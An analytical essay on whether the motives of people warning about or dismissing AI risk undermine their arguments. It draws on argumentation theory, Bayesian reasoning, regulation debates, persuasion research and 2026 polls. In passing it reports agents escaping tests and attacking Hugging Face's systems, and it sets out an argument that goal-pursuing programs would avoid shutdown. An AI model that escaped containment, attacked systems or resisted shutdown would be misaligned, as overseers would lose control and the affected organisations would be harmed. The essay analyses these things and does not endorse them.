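A person with no shares may still have a lot to lose by changing their mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI had a bestseller in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think fears of AI catastrophe are overblown, sell a book called *AI Snake Oil*. Kokotajlo is now famous for his forecasts of disaster and would be embarrassed if the next ten years were uneventful. Many people in AI safety also have friends who share their opinions, and might lose those friends as well as a job if they stopped believing in the danger. Venture investors who decided that the danger was real would risk losing friends too.

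These stakes don't appear in financial disclosures. The best evidence against their influence is a change of mind that hurt the person socially, and Bengio's is a good example. In a 2023 blog post, he described how hard it is for a researcher to accept that his own life's work may be dangerous. Resigning in public is weaker evidence, because a person who does so loses one set of colleagues but often wins the admiration of another.

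Independent experts can also be wrong together. In 2016 the researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2061, and by late 2024 they expected it by 2042. At least one of those estimates must be far out, though neither group had an obvious reason to shade it. Experts read the same papers and listen to the same famous colleagues, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. Statisticians have a formula for how much this reduces the value of a crowd:

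effective number of opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of 1,580 people have a correlation of only 0.1, their average is about as reliable as that of ten people whose errors are unrelated. The correlation is a guess, but it shows why a large survey can rule out the idea that only companies are worried without establishing how great the danger is.

### Dissenters and their interests

Everything above also applies to people who dismiss the danger. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued that many of them have an "obvious conflict of interest" because AI developers' salaries, stock options and reputations depend on their work being allowed to continue. He compared them with the tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe and the oil companies that denied climate change, and said that any ethics panel would flag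 the conflict. He also thought we have no historical reason to expect people in an industry to support limits on it.

Yampolskiy's argument usefully corrects the idea that only people worried about AI have motives. But it fits less well now that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for at least some limits. It also applies to Yampolskiy himself, since his career is in AI safety. He likened sceptics to people who deny a scientific consensus, but a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey put the danger at 1% or less. He would answer that most AI researchers aren't experts on safety, just as an expert on cement needn't know where to put the emergency exits. That is fair, but it also weakens the survey as evidence for his side.

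Yampolskiy treats self-interest as only one cause of scepticism, and spends most of the paper on the sceptics' reasons. Yann LeCun has given several. He says that the wish to dominate comes from evolution and that machines needn't have it. He expects engineers to build guardrails into AI systems and to improve them gradually, as they did with jet engines. He also thinks today's systems are too limited to be a threat. Alliancy, in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), quoted him calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

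LeCun worked for Meta from 2013 until late 2025, and has since founded an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. It is developing an alternative to language models, so his low opinion of them now helps promote his company. But he held the same opinion at Meta while Meta was spending billions on language models, which counts in favour of his sincerity. His confidence that AI can be made safe has suited the interests of both Meta and his new company. His argument also depends more on that confidence now, because if his new approach succeeds, he can no longer say that AI systems are too limited to be dangerous.

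Andrew Ng, who accused large companies of spreading fear of AI, once compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He has founded several AI businesses and joined Amazon's board in 2024. Amazon is Anthropic's largest outside shareholder, so a company Ng helps oversee would profit if that fear helped Anthropic shut out competitors.

Other dissenters have much less at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that businesses take decades to adopt a powerful technology, which gives everyone time to respond, and that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of extinction. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a machine could be smart enough to defeat humanity but too stupid to understand what people had asked it to do. In June 2023, she and LeCun debated the danger against Bengio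 and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto. Mitchell and Bengio were both academics with little money at stake, and they still disagreed, so readers have to judge their arguments to decide which of them is right.

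## Deciding what a proven motive shows about the argument

Readers would have to judge Mitchell's and Bengio's arguments on their merits even if one of them owned shares in Anthropic, because anyone can check the reasons given in an argument. Testimony has to be taken on the speaker's word, so its value depends on how honest and well informed the speaker is. When Amodei argues that a program good at finding security flaws would also be useful to criminals, readers can check the reasoning themselves. But they have to take his word for what an unreleased model did inside Anthropic, so his fortune in Anthropic shares is relevant to whether they should believe him.

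Most warnings about AI mix the two, so a proven motive can damage part of a warning and leave the rest as it was.

### When the speaker's interests are a fair subject

Someone who rejects a claim by pointing to the speaker's interests, instead of addressing the reasons given, is making a circumstantial ad hominem argument. According to Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, textbooks usually treat such an attack as irrelevant and therefore always a fallacy. The philosopher Douglas Walton thought it was sometimes legitimate.

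In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (1993), Krabbe and Walton give the example of Wilma, who argues that reports of acid rain are exaggerated and that preventing it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company, which she hadn't mentioned. Krabbe and Walton think Bob has helped the discussion, because Wilma now has to offer something better than her word. But Bob has to listen if she does, for example by citing an investigation by an independent agency. He would be wrong to treat her directorship as a refutation.

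Krabbe and Walton call Bob's attack the "bias type" and prefer to reserve "circumstantial" for the complaint that someone's words conflict with their other commitments. Wilma can't avoid both complaints. If she said instead that acid rain was a serious problem, Bob could ask why she helped to run a company that caused it. They call this the Houtlosser Dilemma, after Peter Houtlosser, who pointed it out at a summer school in 1991. Amodei is in much the same position. If he said that AI was safe, critics would compare him with a tobacco executive, and when he says that it is dangerous, they ask why he sells it. We can't learn much about AI from criticism that he would face whatever he said.

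A harsher version is that nothing a person with such interests says can ever be trusted. Krabbe and Walton call this "poisoning the well" and think it is always a fallacy in a discussion meant to settle a disagreement, because it leaves the other person no way to reply.

For the charge of inconsistency, Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, lists four questions, which in plainer words are:

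1. Does the evidence show that the speaker has two commitments that conflict?
2. Could the speaker explain the conflict?
3. Does the speaker's argument depend on their credibility?
4. Does the critic conclude only that the speaker is less credible, or that the claim is false?

Walton applies them to a parent who smokes and tells her child not to. The child can fairly ask whether she means it. She might explain the conflict by saying that she has tried to stop and that nicotine is addictive. But smoking harms lungs whatever the parent does, so the child would be foolish to conclude that it is safe. Amodei says he builds what he warns about because less careful companies would build it anyway. We should press him harder than the parent because, unlike her, he gets rich from what he does. But if his explanation failed, we would learn only about Amodei, not about the technology.

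Hitchcock goes further than Walton and denies that there is an ad hominem fallacy. He holds that a fallacy must be a common, deceptive mistake in reasoning, and he thinks people seldom offer a personal attack as proof that an argument fails. One of his examples is a fur-trade executive's letter that listed Brigitte Bardot's convictions for inciting hatred after she had asked Canada to end its seal hunt. Hitchcock considers the convictions relevant because press reports attributed no arguments to her and covered the appeal mainly because she was famous. Jacob Coxon's resignation attracted attention for a similar reason. Other people had been making his argument for years, and the news was that somebody from Anthropic was now making it, so it was fair to ask who had arranged the publicity.

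### Explaining an error before finding one

Hitchcock may be too generous to the AI debate, where people do sometimes reason from a motive to the conclusion that there is no danger. In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis named this habit Bulverism, after an invented character called Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he would never need to refute anybody, because he could assume that his opponent was wrong and explain what had led him to the error.

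Lewis called this Bulverism. He insisted on showing that someone is wrong before explaining why, though he didn't deny that wishes and interests distort people's beliefs. If a man thinks he has plenty of money in the bank, Lewis wrote, we have to add up his accounts, not study his psychology, to find out whether this is wishful thinking. If his total is wrong, his psychology may help explain the mistake.

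In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball presents the destruction of humanity by AI as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". That history is doubtful, because Alan Turing suggested in 1951, long before there was an AI industry, that machines might eventually take control. Even if the industry had made the story up, someone would still have to check whether it was true.

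Thomas Dekeyser of the University of Southampton was more careful when he discussed Coxon's resignation in NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026). He said he hesitates over talk of extinction from Anthropic or OpenAI because it benefits companies "looking for immense investment". Hesitating is a sensible response to testimony from an interested party, and it leaves open whether the testimony is true. The presenter told listeners that Anthropic gives NPR money.

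Safety advocates do this too. Yampolskiy explains why sceptics go wrong before he lists their arguments, which is the order Lewis complained about. He quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair on how hard it is to make a man understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. He does address the sceptics' arguments afterwards, so the fault is partly the order in which he presents his material.

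In their paper on evidence-based policy, Casper and colleagues print three pleas for more evidence and ask readers which came from the AI debate and which from people who cast doubt on the dangers of tobacco and fossil fuels. The three are hard to tell apart, which is their point. But people ask for more evidence when they are right as well as when they are stalling, so the same plea could be wrong about cigarettes in 1965 and right about AI in 2024.

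### How far a motive weakens a warning

We can work out roughly what a motive does to the value of testimony. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that, before anyone speaks, we think there is a 20% chance that some risk is serious. An expert with no stake would warn us 90% of the time if it were serious and 10% of the time if it weren't. She warns us. Then:

belief after the warning = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

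Among 100 hypothetical risks of this kind, 20 are serious, and she warns about 18 of them. She also warns about 8 of the 80 that are not serious, so 18 of her 26 warnings are correct.

Now suppose that she makes money from warnings, and would therefore warn us 60% of the time about a risk that wasn't serious. She still gives 18 correct warnings, but now gives 48 false ones:

belief after the warning = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%

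Because of the profit motive, the warning now raises our belief by only seven percentage points, from 20% to 27%, instead of 49. It still raises our belief because even this expert warns more often when the danger is real. If she were so greedy that she warned 90% of the time either way, we would learn nothing from her warning and stay at 20%. Learning that she profits therefore doesn't justify deciding that the risk is probably small.

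A warning should lower our belief that a risk is serious only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the risk isn't serious than when it is. For example, a company might readily talk about a remote danger that makes its product sound impressive, but keep quiet about a real one that could get it sued. If it warned about 60% of the risks that weren't serious and 30% of those that were, a warning would lower our belief from 20% to 11%.

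An accuser who wants to treat a company's alarm as a sign of safety has to show a pattern like that. A little evidence supports one. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, and that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. But OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of the incidents in which their models broke out of tests in 2026. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens commends them for this and says they could easily have kept quiet. He may give OpenAI too much credit, since Hugging Face had already reported the attack on its systems.

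We should treat reassurance from people with a stake the same way. Suppose an unbiased expert would call a serious risk harmless 10% of the time and a harmless one harmless 90% of the time. If that expert calls the risk harmless, our 20% probability that it is serious should fall to less than 3%. If an investor in AI start-ups would call a serious risk harmless 60% of the time, and a harmless one harmless 90% of the time, the same statement from him should lower our 20% only to 14%.

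It also matters whether the speakers are independent of each other. If five executives with the same stake all issued the warning that raised our estimate to 27%, treating them as independent witnesses would raise it to 65%. But if they all issued it for the same reason, the last four would add no evidence and our estimate should stay at 27%. A single further warning from an expert with no stake would raise it from 27% to 77%. The survey of AI researchers therefore deserves more attention than another essay by a chief executive, although the researchers' errors aren't fully independent either.

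### Which parts of the case depend on trust

A proven motive at Anthropic or OpenAI weakens the claims about AI risk that only a company can check more than it weakens those that readers can check themselves.

Anthropic's figures on research automation are the clearest example. In September 2026, it said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic decided what counted as leading, kept the records, and used its own models to make the ratings, which it acknowledged. The figure supports warnings about AI that improves itself, but it also suits a company that tells investors it has to automate research to keep up with competitors. A generous definition of "leads" would be enough to inflate the figure without anyone at Anthropic lying. If we ignored the figure, we would know less about how soon self-improving AI might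 arrive, but we would have the same reasons to think it dangerous.

Outside investigations require less trust in the companies. METR published its own account of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. According to the Harvard Gazette, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported separate incidents in which agents behaved improperly towards real people and businesses during security tests of the two companies' models. The institute ran these tests itself, so it didn't have to rely on a company's description. British taxpayers fund the institute, and it doesn't gain financially when Anthropic's share price rises.

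Both bodies still depend on the companies for access. An investigator who sees only the records OpenAI hands over may write an honest report that misses the most important thing. Mickens called the companies' explanations plausible, but said the public couldn't verify the timeline or know whether the companies had left anything out. Funding also matters, because the institute might get a bigger budget if ministers are frightened, and METR relies on donors who already worry about AI. Readers can reasonably ask any evaluator whether it chose its own tests, whether it saw the original records, and whether the company could veto the report.

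A reader can check a published theoretical argument without trusting anyone. Suppose a program can either let its operators switch it off or carry on, and carrying on lets it reach any one of three other outcomes. If somebody gave the four outcomes random values, being switched off would be the best of them a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, a program that pursued the best outcome would avoid being switched off. With ten other outcomes instead of three, it would avoid shutdown ten times out of eleven. It would do so even though nobody gave it a wish to survive, because staying on is useful for most of the goals it could have.

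Alexander Turner and his colleagues proved a much more general version in 2021. Readers can check the arithmetic above without knowing who Turner is or what he owns, and they can find its weak points the same way. Developers don't choose goals at random, and a trained system may not pursue the best outcome by any measure. Turner has since objected to people treating the theorem as a description of trained systems. Finding out whether real systems resist shutdown takes experiments, and it matters again who runs them.

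Yampolskiy offers a simpler argument that he considers close to undeniable. Someone might build a dangerous AI on purpose, and he thinks it is hard to see what could be done about that. The argument shows that a system needn't develop strange goals of its own to be a threat, but it doesn't show that the builder could make it powerful enough to threaten everyone, or that other people couldn't stop it with their own AI. We can see this gap without asking about his career. He also recalls that some senior researchers contacted the people who first published the point, worried about its effect on research funding. Their worry is evidence about their motives and has no bearing on whether the argument works.

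| Evidence | Whom readers have to trust | What would reduce the need for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure for research that Claude leads | Anthropic, for the definition, the records and the ratings | Outsiders rate a random sample of the same work |
| Companies' reports of their own incidents | The companies, for completeness | The organisations affected publish their own records |
| METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack | METR for its judgement, OpenAI for access | A second team examines the original records |
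| Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | The institute, and the companies for access to models | Another government's testers repeat them |
| Published theoretical arguments | Nobody | Readers check the premises and the steps |

### Casado's demand for evidence of added risk

Opponents of AI rules also have arguments that would need an answer even if every safety advocate had selfless motives. One example is Martin Casado's argument in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose portfolio would mostly benefit from light regulation, but that doesn't show that his argument is wrong.

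Casado points out that governments have spent decades writing rules for computer systems, and that these already apply to AI. He argues that new rules should therefore deal only with "marginal risk", meaning the danger AI adds to what existing computers pose. He says early internet worms posed a new danger that justified a change in policy, but nobody had shown the same for AI by December 2024, when the discussion still rested on "research questions and hypotheticals". He recalls that people had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release and had expected deepfakes to distort the 2024 presidential election, and says neither fear came true.

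Part of the reply is that some of the evidence has since appeared. Computer break-ins are not new, but an AI system that breaks into another company's computers without being told to is a good candidate for an added risk.

Casper and his colleagues give a more general reply, which separates substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. Without them, the companies own most of the evidence and choose what to release. A good record so far is also weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger, for example,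 completed nine missions before it exploded on the tenth.

They list 15 such measures, including registering the largest models, reporting incidents, getting outside risk assessments and documenting how to shut a system down. In February 2025, they found that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. California's SB 53 has since added some reporting duties for the largest developers.

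This is a convincing answer to Casado on testing and disclosure, but much less so on pacing or a power to block releases, which are substantive rules. Someone who wants those rules has to argue that a catastrophe would be too large and too permanent for us to wait for one, and that test results can count as evidence before it happens. I think most people would accept this argument for a model that had just helped testers design a weapon, and fewer would accept it for a model that was just very capable.

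### Poor engineering

Gary McGraw, a veteran security researcher who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, thinks people have misread the incidents of 2026. According to The Indian Express, he objects to companies describing their models as escaping or lying, because he holds the people who built and deployed the models responsible for any harm. He called the test environment in the Hugging Face case "very badly engineered" and said the companies' warnings were largely public relations.

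Others in computer security agree with much of this. WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, reported that OpenAI's own conference presentation had dispelled the idea that the attack happened too fast for anyone to stop it, and blamed people for failing to control the agents. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* also blames poor governance. Both companies sell security products, so they gain if customers believe better security can manage these dangers, but they also gain if customers are frightened. In IT Brew's *AI threats and risk are changing how we see the technology*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained that ordinary safeguards such as access control seemed to have been "an afterthought" for many developers.

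McGraw is probably right about the test environment, but poor engineering and a dangerous model can both contribute to the same accident. A less capable model would presumably have stayed inside the same badly built environment. Mickens says that his research group published designs for stronger test environments in 2025, and that some people told the group it was guarding against science fiction. So the engineering fault was avoidable, and people who worried about capable models had anticipated it.

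The remaining disagreement is about whether better engineering can contain each new generation of models. McGraw's diagnosis is enough if it can, but not if models improve at finding flaws faster than engineers improve at removing them. We can't tell which will happen from one incident or from McGraw's explanation of it.

His diagnosis also supports some regulation. If one of the richest companies in the field built a bad test environment, outsiders have a reason to inspect the next one. McGraw wants regulators to make companies disclose their systems' architecture, training data and testing. He rejects the outside evaluators Amodei wants to place inside companies, comparing them to cult members reporting on their own cult. He and Amodei therefore disagree about the remedy at least as much as about the danger.

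### Open-weight models and national competitiveness

In a 2025 statement, Nvidia accused Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture against open source, and said that this would make AI less safe and was not "the way for America to win" (Fortune, 2025). Even if we set aside the accusation about his motive, we still have to answer the two objections.

The case for open-weight models is serious. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Researchers can examine it in ways that a company with a closed model wouldn't allow, and small businesses can keep using it even if a supplier changes its prices. Rules that made publishing these models too risky for developers would remove these benefits, including some that help safety research.

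Amodei replied that the whole dispute about open source is a "red herring". According to Fortune, he argued that language models are so opaque that nobody can develop them in the open the way people develop ordinary software. He has a point, because a programmer can read source code and see what it does, but can learn very little from reading a model's billions of numbers. But this answers only the claim that open weights let everyone see how a model works, and the hospital can keep its records private without understanding the numbers.

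A better reply is that nobody can recall published weights, so it makes sense to test the most capable models before anyone publishes them and to leave the rest alone. Testers should apply Casado's own standard and ask how much publishing a model would add to what people can already do with available models. If it would add very little, they have no good reason to stop it. This rule would still place some burden on developers of the most capable open-weight models, and its supporters should admit that.

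The competitiveness argument is that a country that slows its own companies helps other countries. Kahn's comparison with restaurants, which survive food-safety rules, is a fair answer for audits and disclosure but a weaker one for delays. If Chinese developers trail American ones by about four months, the same gap as between open-weight and closed models, a six-week delay in America alone would use up roughly a third of the lead.

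Supporters of pacing answer first that export controls on chips could lengthen the lead and so make room for a wait. Anthropic defends the controls partly by arguing that they protect America's advantage. It would also profit from them, but whether they lengthen the lead is a factual question. Theulterior answer is that a lead is worth less if the danger is losing control of the system, because a country gains little by being first to build an AI it can't control. This answer depends on accepting the risk, so it won't persuade anyone who shares Casado's doubts. People who give the risk even a 10% chance have to weigh the danger of losing control against the danger of losing the lead, and that choice depends on how likely other countries are to agree to wait.

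### Why motives matter more in the drafting of a rule

Whether an AI system could escape human control depends on the system and the people running it. Lobbying can change what the public believes about this, but can't make the system safer or more dangerous. By contrast, the people who write a bill decide its revenue threshold. If they own shares in a company just above that threshold, their financial interest can directly change the rule.

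Many rules could also address the same danger, and they would make different people rich. DuPont stood to profit from limits on chemicals that really were destroying the ozone layer. That profit was a reason to tax the windfall but not to doubt the chemistry. Similarly, someone convinced by Amodei of the danger could accept his case for outside evaluators and still object to Accenture as the evaluator. A law can contain a self-serving clause even when the argument that the risk is real is sound. The argument may even help the clause pass, because legislators who are worried about the danger have less patience for the details.

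We also depend most on testimony when judging the details of a rule. A company may be the only body that knows what a test costs or which safeguards are practical. If it would recommend the version of a rule that favours it whether or not that version was best for the public, its recommendation is almost no evidence of which version is best.

It is useful to compare a proposed rule with the danger its author describes. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* did this with an earlier essay by Amodei, who wanted transparency laws first and binding rules later, although he thought binding rules might be necessary within a year. Transformer pointed out that California had passed SB 53, which was only a transparency law, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. If Amodei was right about the danger, he should have asked for stronger rules at once. A company that wanted to avoid binding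 rules would propose such a sequence, but so would a sincere person who thought Congress would accept nothing more. In either case, the mismatch was a reason to improve the proposal, not to dismiss the danger. Amodei has since asked for binding rules.

Amodei has also given legislators a good reason not to leave the drafting to him. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Amodei told *60 Minutes* he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". Handing the decisions to officials won't reassure everyone, since officials have their own interests. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei thinks people suspect both companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

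Legislators can reduce the need for trust by giving different jobs to different groups. Anthropic and OpenAI can supply evidence about what their models do, since they have most of it. People without AI investments can set the thresholds and publish their reasons, and an agency can choose the evaluators and charge the companies for them. Open-weight developers and small companies should see the draft early enough to point out clauses that would hurt them without improving safety. Frontier developers can comment too, and it would be useful to know whether they object to the clauses that weaken the rule or only to those that cost them money.

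## How audiences respond to the accusation

Few people who hear the accusation that Anthropic wants to capture its regulator will read the bill. Most know only the accusation and perhaps a sentence or two of the warning it responds to. Psychologists have studied how people respond when they know this little, though mostly on topics other than AI.

### Attacking the motive or the evidence

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment run first on 439 American college students and then on 199 adults from an internet panel. Participants read 24 scientific claims, each credited to a named researcher. Twelve claims served only to disguise the study's purpose. Of the other 12, six appeared alone and six came with a sentence attacking the researcher, the research or both. The claims were invented or obscure so that participants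 wouldn't start with firm opinions.

In one of them, a Dr. Martinez said that a chemical in a foot powder lowered the risk of some cancers. Some participants then learned that his study had no control group, and others that the manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for over eight years. Everyone rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". Barnes and colleagues compared the ratings after an attack with the average rating for the same claim on its own. The number in brackets is Cohen's *d*, the fall in the rating divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers were.

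| Sentence added to the claim | Fall among students | Fall among adults |
|---|---|---|
| The research had a flaw | 0.63 points (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| The researcher had a conflict of interest | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| He had faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| He had faked data in this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| His degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
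| His colleagues thought him sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

The differences among the first four rows could be due to chance, so a conflict of interest did about as much damage as a flaw in the research. The two attacks on competence had no reliable effect. Calling a warning's author greedy therefore discredits the warning more than calling the author careless, and it takes less work than finding a mistake. Such accusations presumably work against true claims too. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites say conflicts of interest are rife in medicine.

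The researchers had expected attacks on the evidence to do more harm than attacks on the person, and a combination of the two to do the most, but neither prediction came true. They suggest that one attack may remove most of the trust that can be lost, leaving little for a second to remove. If so, a critic who has a good objection to Amodei's evidence gains little by adding that he is rich.

The participants may have been reasonable, since they had only Dr. Martinez's word, and the company that paid him would profit if people believed it. With AI, by contrast, people usually know something about the subject already, and they may hear a reply from the accused. It also takes some explaining to show how an AI company would profit if people believed its product threatened humanity, whereas a foot-powder company would obviously profit if people believed its powder prevented cancer.

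### Speaking against one's own interest

A warning that seems to hurt the person who gives it can be unusually persuasive. In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an argument about the powers of courts and prosecutors, credited either to a prosecutor or to a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded few readers when he argued for giving the courts less power, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for giving them more.

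In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied why speakers are more persuasive when they take an unexpected position. Participants read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment from an industrial polluter. The speech persuaded those who were told he had a pro-business background or audience more than those who thought his background or audience was environmentalist. The researchers distinguished two suspicions a listener might have. The speaker's background may have shown him only one side of the question (knowledge bias), or he may know better but tell the audience what it wants to hear (reporting bias). A speech that goes against expectation weakens whichever suspicion the listener had.

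The effect also appears in research on climate change, a politically divided subject. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found in 2018 that corrections of false climate claims worked best when they came from Republicans, whose party is usually more doubtful about climate change than the Democrats are.

A chief executive who says that his own industry could cause a catastrophe, and asks the government to restrain it, seems to gain credibility as Walster's criminal did, by arguing against his own interest. The accusations remove that advantage by treating his warnings as advertising and the rules he asks for as a way to shut out competitors. An accuser doesn't need to work out whether a rule would be profitable, because a plausible story about how it might be is enough to make the warning look self-interested. That story is harder to tell about Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI shares so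 that he could criticise the company, or about a professor with no AI business.

A direct test of the accusation's effect in AI would show three groups the same warning, attributed to a chief executive for one group, an academic for another and an employee who had resigned for the third. Half of each group would then read an accusation about the speaker's motives. The experimenters should measure belief in the danger separately from support for a rule, because an accusation could lower belief while raising support.

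### Whether talk of extinction distracts the public

Some critics charge that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether it has this effect on readers. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with.

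This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, but the experiments tested only readers. Legislators have limited time for hearings and editors have limited space on front pages, so both may neglect present harms even if they are as worried about them as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on official agendas, funding and regulators as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms.

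Counting hearings or articles could help test whether talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms, but the counts would need careful interpretation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the charge into steps, one of which is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. It suggests that ChatGPT may instead have caused the investment, which then caused the talk. ChatGPT also made people more interested in AI's present harms, so coverage of both subjects could have grown at once. Someone who alleges distraction would have to show that coverage of present harms grew less than it would have without the talk of extinction.

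### What Americans said in 2026

Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September, just after Amodei called for a slowdown, and asked directly about the motives of AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half thought these leaders genuinely believe their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, called the sceptics a loud minority.

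The question covered only one of the accusations, so someone who thought Amodei wanted to burden start-ups had no answer that fitted. The two answers are also compatible, since an executive can believe a warning and enjoy the publicity. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the former technology executive Steve Dowling attributed such warnings to a mix of fundraising, self-justification, attracting an audience and a little ego, none of which requires the executive to be lying.

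Most people seem ready to believe in mixed motives. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether AI companies were encouraging people to use AI for each of four reasons. Seventy-eight percent said yes to "give themselves more power" and 71% said yes to "make scientific and medical advancements." Those figures add up to 149%, so at least about half must have said yes to both. The question was about promoting AI, though, and people may judge a company's reasons for warning about it differently.

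Other polls measured worry about AI or trust in the people who run the industry. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* covers a CNBC and Generation Lab poll of young adults, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* covers the network's September poll. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the Reuters/Ipsos results, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports those of the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

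| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC/Generation Lab, published in August | 1,088 people aged 18–34 | Do you trust this person to act responsibly on AI? (nine names) | Distrust of 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir, 75% for Amodei, 65% for Satya Nadella |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Will AI harm people, and should development slow down? | Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people; they preferred slowing it to stopping it |
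| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC, published in October | U.S. adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |

Young adults' distrust of AI executives doesn't depend much on what they say about danger. 75% distrusted Amodei, who warns constantly, and the same share distrusted Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company. About 70% distrusted Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who complains about alarmism. Distrusting Amodei doesn't usually mean opposing regulation, either. Only 8% of the sample said AI shouldn't be regulated, so at least 67% distrusted him without rejecting regulation.

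People can distrust AI companies and still worry about AI. Many were worried before they had heard of Amodei. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, talked to the Associated Press about self-driving trucks taking his job and about the film *Terminator*. Distrust can also make a danger seem worse. A person who thinks a nuclear power station's owners are greedy will want more inspections, even if the owners were the first to mention the risk of an accident. According to The Straits Times, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm, and 69% said they had followed the news that the companies wanted a slowdown. At least 42% must have been in both groups, and the companies' appeals evidently hadn't reassured them.

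The published figures from the Politico poll don't show whether the people who suspect marketing also doubt the danger. Landymore reports that 22% of the sample saw a very small risk to humanity or none, slightly fewer than the 26% who suspected marketing. The two groups could be mostly the same people. If they were, the accusation might have made them doubt the danger, or they might have doubted it first and then needed a reason executives would talk about it.

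### Who believes which accusation

Each accusation appeals to people who already hold the political views behind it. Market liberals such as Andreessen expect regulation to protect large companies, so they suspect safety advocates of seeking barriers to entry. Critics of corporate power expect large companies to mislead the public, so they suspect that warnings about AI are advertising or a distraction. Companies in the industry use whichever accusation suits them. OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of marketing through fear, and Nvidia, one of Anthropic's suppliers, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of regulatory capture.

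Most voters in both parties distrust AI companies. Blaze Media's *AI's PR is in the toilet*, a conservative opinion piece, says the left has long disliked powerful corporations, while the right turned against technology companies after fights over social media censorship and the use of corporate power for political causes. In the May CBS News poll, 83% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans thought AI companies wanted more power for themselves. The gap was wider on safety. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a progressive advocacy group's poll of 2,257 likely voters, found that 78% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans did not trust the companies to give safety enough priority.

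Some people also raise companies' motives when a pollster hasn't listed them as an answer. In a YouGov study that used an AI interviewer, 32% of respondents brought up corporate responsibility, a category that included worries about profit, openness and explaining AI's limits to the public. The category is too broad to show that a third of respondents distrusted the warnings.

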